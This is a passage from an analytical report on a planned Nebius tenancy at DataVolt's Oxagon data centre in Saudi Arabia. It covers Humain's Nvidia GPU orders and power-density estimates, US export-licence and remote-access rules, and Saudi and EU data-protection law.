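If Nexithon is right, Nebius's 50 MW out of 100 MW would meet the requirement exactly. Talks that had not yet produced a contract would also count, and a DataVolt representative described the talks with Nebius as advanced. However, neither DataVolt nor Infra has disclosed a loan application for Oxagon, and half a building is a natural size for a first tenant, so this does not establish that the companies announced the framework partly to qualify for a loan from Infra.

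The margin would be thin because "up to 50 MW" allows a final contract for 40 MW, and DataVolt would then need another customer for 10 MW. If Infra treated the 360 MW first phase as the project, Nebius would account for only 14%. Humain could cover the shortfall by reserving space for itself, provided Infra counts a developer's own use.

Oxagon would also have to meet Infra's other conditions. It exceeds the 10 MW minimum, and a liquid-cooled building should meet the target of keeping total power use to no more than 1.4 times the IT load. Infra also requires a design that lets engineers service any component without shutting the computers down, a location in a designated data-centre hub, and access to undersea cables on neutral terms. DataVolt has not published enough about the building or its cables to show whether it meets these last three requirements.

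A commercial bank would probably be stricter than Infra and ask for a signed lease. If DataVolt announces a bank loan that depends on rent from Nebius, a binding contract very likely exists, even if nobody has published it. A loan from Infra, or one that Humain guarantees, would show that the building is funded but would be much weaker evidence that it has a tenant.

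## Humain's expanded Nvidia order

On the day of the Nebius framework, Humain also announced plans to add up to 84 MW of Nvidia computing, or about 27,000 GPUs. Nebius is unlikely to use any of them at Oxagon, because Humain intends to have them running before the building there opens. Most of the order still depends on final agreements.

### What is firm

Humain's public post gave the total capacity, an estimated number of GPUs and a rough timetable, but no contract value, customers, financing or exact dates, according to EconoTimes. The more detailed breakdown comes from The National, which interviewed Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin. Nvidia does not appear to have published its own announcement.

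The smaller part of the order is 14 MW of HGX B300 systems, about 6,000 GPUs, which Humain plans to start installing in the fourth quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW, about 21,000 GPUs, would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. An unnamed US customer would get 50 MW of the Vera Rubin capacity by June 2027, and Humain's own cloud service would get the remaining 20 MW in July or August.

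Both Vera Rubin projects, which make up five-sixths of the 84 MW, are still subject to final agreements and deployment plans. No such condition is reported for the B300 part, which makes it the firmest, although Humain does not appear to have confirmed since October that installation has begun. "Order" may be too strong a word, because Humain described an expanded partnership and has not disclosed a purchase contract.

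Humain's November loan for GPUs may pay for part of the order, but neither Humain nor the lender appears to have said which machines it would buy. Nexithon Technologies gives a figure of 25 MW for the loan, which is more than the B300 part of the order but less than the 34 MW left after the US customer's share.

### Two separate 50 MW projects

Two customers, each taking 50 MW from Humain and announced on the same day, are easy to confuse.

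| | Unnamed US customer | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 50 MW | Up to 50 MW |
| Location | Not public | Oxagon |
| Target date | June 2027 | Phased opening from the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| GPUs | Vera Rubin, about 15,000 | Nvidia, model and number not public |
| Who would buy the GPUs | Humain | Nebius, if the contract is for colocation |
| Status | Awaiting a final agreement | Preliminary framework agreement |

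The dates are the best evidence that the US customer's machines will go somewhere other than Oxagon, whose first halls are due to open at least three months after June 2027. That is also too late for the 20 MW due in July or August and for the B300 systems due while the site is still under construction. EconoTimes does not mention Oxagon in its account of the order, and no public link between the two has emerged.

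The 50 MW building that MIS is constructing for Humain would fit better, because completion around March 2027 would leave about three months to install the computers. But no source connects the building to the US customer, and Humain has other sites in Riyadh and Dammam. A site in the United States is less likely, because Amin told The National that Humain was bringing these generations of Nvidia computing "into Saudi Arabia".

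If the US customer's project slipped by six months or more, Oxagon would become a possible site. Half of the first 100 MW there has no announced customer, and another 50 MW would fill it exactly. But Arab News called Nebius the campus's first customer on the day Humain announced the Nvidia expansion, and Humain would probably have announced a second customer for the same building too.

Several American companies have plans with Humain, including xAI, Together AI and Amazon. Amazon's first stage in Riyadh is also up to 50 MW, so the size is too common to identify the customer. The 50 MW contract with AIB that dpa-AFX reported is unrelated, because Nebius is the tenant in that deal.

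### How many GPUs fit into 50 MW

Dividing the power by the number of GPUs gives a rough rate for each generation:

14 MW ÷ 6,000 = about 2.3 kW per B300 GPU

70 MW ÷ 21,000 = about 3.3 kW per Vera Rubin GPU

At the second rate, 50 MW holds about 15,000 GPUs. These figures include much more than the chip, because each GPU needs a share of the ordinary processors, memory, network and storage around it. They may also include cooling, since Humain has not specified whether the 84 MW is IT load or total supply.

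Nvidia's specifications broadly support both rates. A B300 in an HGX server can draw about 1.1 kW. The whole server, which Supermicro lists with eight GPUs, draws around 15 kW, or 1.9 kW per GPU. The network, storage and some cooling add another 0.4 kW, bringing the total to 2.3 kW per GPU.

A Rubin GPU can draw 1.8 kW or more. The main system built with it, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Nvidia Vera processors (HPE, 2026). Estimates of the rack's power range from about 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU. At the upper end, Humain's 3.3 kW per GPU would leave almost no power for cooling, so the 70 MW is either IT load or based on racks running at a lower power setting.

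Power per GPU rises by about 40% between generations, mainly because Nvidia puts more circuitry and faster memory into each GPU. The Vera Rubin rack also has one ordinary processor for every two GPUs, whereas an HGX server usually has one for every four. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at roughly three times the speed of a B300 in the low-precision arithmetic used to run trained models, so on paper a megawatt of Vera Rubin does about twice as much of that work with fewer GPUs. GPU counts are therefore a poor way to compare sites that use different generations.

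Nvidia has also changed how it counts GPUs. Each Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon. Nvidia at first counted each piece as a GPU and called the rack NVL144, a name that Supermicro has used, but it now counts each package as one GPU. Humain must also be counting packages, because 21,000 pieces of silicon would make only 10,500 packages, each needing an implausible 6.7 kW.

A Japanese project has a much lower density. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it would work with Noetra, a state-backed Japanese company, on a 140 MW data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) gives the number of racks as 382, which confirms that the companies count 72 GPUs per rack.

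| Project | Power | GPUs | Power per GPU | GPUs in 50 MW at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, HGX B300 | 14 MW | 6,000 | 2.3 kW | 21,400 |
| Humain, first Nvidia data centre planned in 2025 | 50 MW | 18,000 | 2.8 kW | 18,000 |
| Humain, Vera Rubin | 70 MW | 21,000 | 3.3 kW | 15,000 |
| Noetra, Vera Rubin | 140 MW | 27,500 | 5.1 kW | 9,800 |

Cooling explains part of the gap between the two Vera Rubin projects. Even at 230 kW each, Noetra's racks would draw only 88 MW, or 114 MW with 30% added for overheads. The remaining 26 MW could be for storage, other computers or later expansion. For Nebius, the plausible range therefore starts at about 10,000 Rubin GPUs, and 15,000 is near the top. The number depends on whether Nebius's 50 MW is IT load.

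With only about 300 Rubin GPUs per megawatt, Nebius would have to charge roughly $9.50 per GPU-hour to earn $25 million per MW a year, compared with $5.70 for a GPU that uses 2 kW.

### Earlier plans and what is running

Humain and Nvidia announced their first plan in May 2025, for up to 500 MW and "several hundred thousand" GPUs over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 chips, according to the text carried by DC Post MEA. The GB300 belongs to the same generation as the HGX B300 but comes in racks of 72. The power and GPU totals are hard to reconcile, since 500 MW is enough for about 215,000 GPUs at the B300 rate and 150,000 at the Vera Rubin rate.

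In November 2025, the plan grew to as many as 600,000 GPUs over three years, some of them in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. At 3.3 kW each, 600,000 GPUs would need about 2 GW, slightly more than the 1.9 GW that Humain's more modest roadmap gives for all its data centres in 2030.

Far fewer GPUs are known to be running. When Humain launched its Nvidia-based cloud at the Leap technology fair, the service had 1.1 MW of HGX B300 systems in operation, according to *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). That is about 470 GPUs, or less than 0.1% of 600,000. According to RCR Wireless News' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*, the first 18,000 Blackwell GPUs were for the delayed data centres in Riyadh and Dammam. Humain does not appear to have announced that the 18,000-GPU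 supercomputer is working. If it is not, Humain's total running capacity, including its AMD machines, is probably nearer 30 MW than 100 MW.

Humain said customers were using more than 90% of the 1.1 MW cluster, which Middle East AI News took as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. The usage rate is encouraging, but the cluster is tiny, and filling 35 MW would be much harder. One of the cluster's first customers is also the Saudi Ministry of Commerce.

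Humain has not specified whether the 84 MW adds to its earlier totals. But it did announce at Leap that its cloud would grow to 35.1 MW by 2027, and the October figures produce exactly that number:

1.1 MW running + 14 MW of B300 + 20 MW of Vera Rubin = 35.1 MW

The match to a tenth of a megawatt is unlikely to be a coincidence. It suggests that 34 of the 84 MW was already in Humain's plans seven weeks earlier, and that the US customer's 50 MW was the new part in October. It also suggests the B300 systems are for Humain's own cloud.

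The 84 MW probably also counts towards the larger totals from 2025, since those were ceilings for everything Humain might buy from Nvidia. It would supply 17% of the 500 MW but only 4.5% of the 600,000 GPUs. If Humain installs the whole order by August 2027, it will have about 15 months left to reach 600,000 and will need to add some 37,000 to 38,000 GPUs every month, more than the entire October order. Humain will therefore almost certainly miss the target by a wide margin unless it has large unannounced orders.

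### Who would buy the GPUs for Nebius

Under colocation, Nebius itself would order the GPUs for Oxagon. Filling 50 MW with Vera Rubin systems would take about 208 racks. Humain could supply fewer than half of them from the October order. After the US customer's share, 20 MW of Vera Rubin capacity remains in that order, and Humain has assigned it to its own cloud.

Nebius has not announced an order for Oxagon and may never do so, because a company with many sites can buy GPUs in bulk and decide later where to send them. The lack of a public order is therefore weak evidence about Nebius's intentions. The racks would still need US export licences to go to Saudi Arabia.

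A Vera Rubin NVL72 needs about four times the 50 kW per rack in the January 2026 design for Oxagon. If DataVolt has not changed that design, Nebius could use smaller servers. HPE, for example, sells one based on the HGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight Rubin GPUs, and a 50 kW rack could probably take two. But Nebius would lose the main advantage of the NVL72, the fast internal links that let 72 GPUs work almost as one. These links matter more for the largest AI models than for smaller jobs.

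Nebius may also want a newer system than Vera Rubin. Nvidia had planned to introduce Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version that needs much denser racks, in the second half of 2027. Vera Rubin would be the safer choice for a new building, since other operators will have had several months' experience with it.

### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia would sell the GPUs to both Humain and Nebius, and it owns part of Nebius. It bought shares in Nebius's $700 million share sale in December 2024 and invested another $2 billion in March 2026. The second investment gave Nebius early access to new Nvidia designs, including Vera Rubin, and was meant to help Nebius grow to more than 5 GW by the end of the decade, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Nebius lands $27bn Meta deal days after receiving investment from Nvidia*.

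Early access is valuable while GPUs are scarce, but Meta will get much of the benefit. Nebius has promised Meta $12 billion of dedicated capacity on one of the first large Vera Rubin installations, with delivery due to begin in early 2027. Vera Rubin should be easier to buy by the time Oxagon opens, and early access will matter more for the GPUs that follow it.

The investment also means Nvidia helps fund its own sales. 50 MW at Oxagon would bring Nvidia around $1.75 billion, based on Jensen Huang's estimate of its share of data-centre spending. That is nearly as much as Nvidia invested in Nebius in March, although that investment is not tied to Oxagon. Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence of demand for computing than one from a company that doesn't sell GPUs, because Nvidia can earn much of the money back even if Nebius's shares do badly.

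Nvidia has little reason to prefer Humain or Nebius at Oxagon, since it gains from either one's growth. Humain's cloud and Nebius would both rent out Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia, so they could compete for the same customers while Humain is also Nebius's landlord or the landlord's partner. Nvidia does have a reason to keep Humain as a customer, because Humain also has agreements with AMD, Qualcomm and Groq (Fortune, 2025). If Vera Rubin racks are scarce in 2027, Nvidia will have to decide how many each company gets, and Humain's US customer is due to receive its machines first.

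## US permission to ship the chips and Saudi rules on foreign data

Anyone shipping advanced GPUs to Saudi Arabia, including those Nebius orders from Nvidia, needs an export licence from the US Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications, usually after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can refuse a licence to protect US national security or foreign policy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the bureau's main concern, which is that a hostile state could use the chips to train AI models for weapons development, espionage or cyberattacks.

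The requirement also covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because their design and production depend on US technology. It applies even if the chips are bought through a Dutch company or assembled outside the United States.

BIS requires licences for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they also belong to the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Saudi Arabia has long been in D:4, which BIS uses to control missile technology. Israel is also in D:4 but is exempt because it belongs to A:6. Oxagon therefore appears to be the only announced Nebius site whose location alone makes a licence necessary.

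### From the AI Diffusion Rule to Humain's authorisation

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. According to the research firm Kharon, one reason was the rule's harm to relations with dozens of countries in the second tier. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, and in the meantime companies made their own judgements about the legal risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

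The withdrawal by itself changed little for Saudi Arabia, because the older requirement for D:4 countries remained. The bigger change was Washington's new willingness to grant licences. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025 but did not announce how many chips the kingdom could buy, Martin reported.

On 19 November 2025, the US authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that this limit applies to each company. The American Bazaar put the value at about $1 billion and noted that the US had previously opposed direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf. Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements",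 which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing with the companies at the time. Hawkins's sources declined to describe the requirements.

The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit applies to computing power and not to the number of chips. Humain's October order illustrates the difference. Its 27,000 GPUs would fit within the limit if each counted as one. But if a Vera Rubin GPU counts as three GB300s, roughly in line with Nvidia's speed ratings, the order is about twice the limit:

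6,000 B300 + (21,000 Vera Rubin × 3) = 69,000 equivalents

The Commerce Department has not published its conversion method. US law keeps licence applications largely confidential, so Humain may have further approvals that nobody has announced.

### What changed in 2026

In mid-January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing rented over the internet (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS has since used its existing powers to restrict some of this access.

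On 31 May BIS issued guidance on companies with parents in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send these companies advanced chips, wherever the companies are located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Russia is one of the embargoed countries, so the restriction would have applied to Nebius if it had moved its headquarters there. It should not apply to Nebius as a Dutch company, though BIS may still ask about any remaining ties to Russia.

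In July BIS eased the rules for the United Arab Emirates. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do the same until 6 April 2027, after which they must apply to keep this right unless they have become US companies. Others can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. In the Federal Register notice, BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military ties with the United States and the UAE's own export controls.

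The notice does not give Saudi Arabia this treatment. Even if the US offered Saudi Arabia the same terms, Nebius would probably have to apply to join a Saudi list because it is not one of the eight American companies.

The largest change came on 19 November, when BIS's new rule on remote access took effect. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the narrower licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips might be diverted from there. American companies can avoid the requirement in those five countries by meeting reporting conditions, but not in Saudi Arabia.

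### The limit on remote access

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent many chips that it could not buy. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. The restriction depends on where the customers are based, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale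 of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, the calculation is:

2,000 × 8 = about 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

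It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's published speeds imply that 60 to 90 Vera Rubin GPUs, or about one rack of 72, would be enough. Nebius could therefore rent only about 0.5% of a full 50 MW to Chinese and other restricted companies before the rule applied. The exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as a unified whole. If Nebius ran Oxagon and its European sites this way, it might have to count restricted customers' combined computing use at all of them towards the limit. Storing backup copies abroad is probably not enough to link two sites, but it is unclear exactly what is.

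It is also unclear how the limit works in a building with several tenants. If BIS treats the first 100 MW as one data centre, customers of the company renting the other half could push the total over the limit. Nebius would then want DataVolt to require every tenant to screen its customers.

The rule also requires a licence if a site starts supplying significant computing to restricted companies after the chips arrive. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get it. At Oxagon, Nebius would own the computers and DataVolt would operate the building, so their contract should specify which of them must get the licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or how it adds sites together.

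### Who would need a licence for Nebius's GPUs

The company that ships the machines normally applies for the licence and identifies the buyer, the recipient and the end user. The likely applicant for Oxagon depends on who buys the GPUs and where they come from.

| Arrangement | Likely applicant | Could Humain's 2025 authorisation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius buys servers and the supplier ships them to Oxagon | The supplier, naming Nebius | Unlikely, because Humain is not the buyer |
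| Nebius moves servers from another country | Nebius | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Humain buys the servers and Nebius sells the cloud service | The supplier, naming Humain and probably Nebius | Possibly, if the conditions and remaining quantity allow it |

Colocation is the most likely arrangement, so Nebius will probably need its own approval. Microsoft obtained licences for its data centres in the United Arab Emirates separately from G42's. Even if the wording of Humain's authorisation allowed other users, Nebius could take up most or all of its limit of 35,000 GB300s. Fifty megawatts could plausibly hold 10,000 to 15,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, equal to 30,000 to 45,000 GB300s by Nvidia's speed ratings.

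A licence would also require Nebius to get permission before sending GPUs bought for Finland to Oxagon, or before handing its GPUs at Oxagon over to Humain if it left. A lender that seized the machines after a default would face the same restriction, which could make them less valuable as collateral.

US conditions for shipping the chips would probably resemble those for other sensitive data centres. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set up a programme to approve data centres in advance. Applicants had to describe their physical and online security and list their customers, then accept inspections and report regularly. For Oxagon, BIS could ask for a count of the installed GPUs, limits on who may enter the halls, and records showing who owns each large customer. BIS now expects data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership from restricted countries. Nebius would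 do most of this work itself, but it would depend on DataVolt for guards, cameras and visitor records.

Neither Nebius nor Nvidia appears to have announced an application to ship chips to Oxagon. Humain received its authorisation about six months after its first Nvidia announcement in May 2025. The first racks would have to arrive by about mid-August 2027 to be working on 1 October, so a similar wait would mean applying by mid-February 2027. Nebius's Dutch headquarters and its contracts with Microsoft and Meta should help, and BIS already has Humain's case as a precedent in the kingdom. Delay or strict conditions seem more likely than refusal.

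### The dispute over exports to the Gulf

Critics mainly fear that chips sent to the Gulf will end up in China. Their best recent evidence comes from outside the Gulf. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the computing company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. Supporters reply that large systems are hard to smuggle. A Vera Rubin rack weighs well over a tonne, and an inspector could count the roughly 208 racks at Oxagon in an afternoon. If Nebius used eight-GPU servers instead, the inspector would have nearly 1,900 smaller machines to check.

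Remote access is a more serious concern because it doesn't require moving any chips. Huawei and Alibaba already offer cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and Martin pointed to other Chinese technology companies seeking business there. The November rule closes much of this gap, but it depends on cloud companies identifying their customers. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary that hides its ownership or split its work among several unconnected providers. BIS can respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing if a government tolerates evasion, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to cooperate.

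Critics also object that GPUs installed abroad are unavailable to American users and harder for the US government to protect. However, Nebius would be free to sell Oxagon's capacity to American customers, and 50 MW is too small to affect the American supply much. The supply objection is stronger against Gulf plans measured in gigawatts. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the region support the concern about protection.

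The main argument for exports is that they keep allies on American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy", which uses access to chips to strengthen relations with the Gulf. The argument is strongest if Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy Chinese chips. That was doubtful in 2025, when a senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. It becomes more likely as Chinese production grows.

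Supporters also point to available electricity, since data centres in the United States can wait years for a grid connection. Saudi Arabia has land, fuel and sunshine, but a site needs a working connection to benefit from them, and DataVolt has not announced one at Oxagon.

DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, has pledged to use no Chinese components or technology, which may help reassure Washington about the supply chain. DataVolt has not published a list of suppliers or appointed an outside auditor. More importantly, the pledge covers equipment, while the new US rule is mainly about customers.

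Nanda also expected no difficulty in getting chips, but he declined to discuss the terms of the US-Saudi agreement. His confidence is weak evidence that Nebius will get a licence, because he spoke in September, before the remote-access rule, and DataVolt would not be the buyer if Nebius installed its own computers.

### Saudi law on data from abroad

Even with a licence, Nebius will have to persuade foreign customers to send their data to Saudi Arabia. The kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law, fully enforceable since September 2024, applies to personal data processed in the country, including data about people who live elsewhere. A German insurer that trained a model on customer records at Oxagon would have to consider Saudi law as well as European law.

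The Saudi law restricts the use and disclosure of personal data, requires companies to report serious breaches, and allows fines of up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million). It also limits transfers out of the kingdom. As written, that limit could apply to sending the insurer's records back to Germany, so Nebius would need a clear legal basis for returning data before it accepted any. Nebius would probably also have to register with the Saudi telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, because it would be a cloud provider controlling its own equipment in the kingdom.

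European law is the larger obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate, and Saudi Arabia is not among them. The insurer and Nebius would normally rely on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission has approved for such transfers. They would also have to assess whether Saudi authorities could obtain the data in ways that EU law does not accept. If so, the companies would have to add safeguards or keep the data in Europe.

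Encryption solves only part of this problem. The insurer can encrypt stored records and keep the keys in Germany, but in ordinary AI training the GPUs work on decrypted data. European data-protection authorities concluded in 2021 that they knew of no effective technical safeguard when a cloud provider needs readable data and local authorities have excessive powers. Nvidia's newer GPUs can shield data from the operator during processing, which weakens that conclusion, though regulators may not accept the technology as sufficient.

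### The proposed data embassy

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create "data embassies" to keep foreign data under foreign law. The idea resembles Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg, where Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data centre with embassy-like protections.

The Saudi draft goes further by including private customers. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, or an operator could run one under that government's law through an agreement between the two states. The draft would also allow a "virtual hub", where a cloud provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' content under the law of an approved foreign country. That country's courts would have jurisdiction over the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce their orders.

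A virtual hub would suit Nebius best. If Saudi Arabia included Germany among the approved foreign countries, the insurer's records at Oxagon could remain under German law, and a Saudi agency that wanted them would have to go through the German legal system. Nebius would need only approval as a provider and a way to keep each country's data separate, not an entire building under foreign law.

The public consultation ended on 14 May 2025, and it is unclear whether the government has since adopted a final law. Customers should assume that ordinary Saudi law applies until an enacted version and a list of approved countries are public. Even if the law is enacted, the GDPR's transfer rules would probably apply, because the computers would remain in Saudi Arabia. The new law would make the insurer's legal assessment easier, but European regulators would also want to see how Saudi authorities behaved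 in practice. The law would not affect the US licence.

A European firm could avoid most of these difficulties by sending Oxagon only data that does not identify people, such as engineering simulations, weather records or properly anonymised text. Nebius can usually choose the location within a region, so a customer with personal data would want a contract that names the permitted countries or excludes Saudi Arabia.
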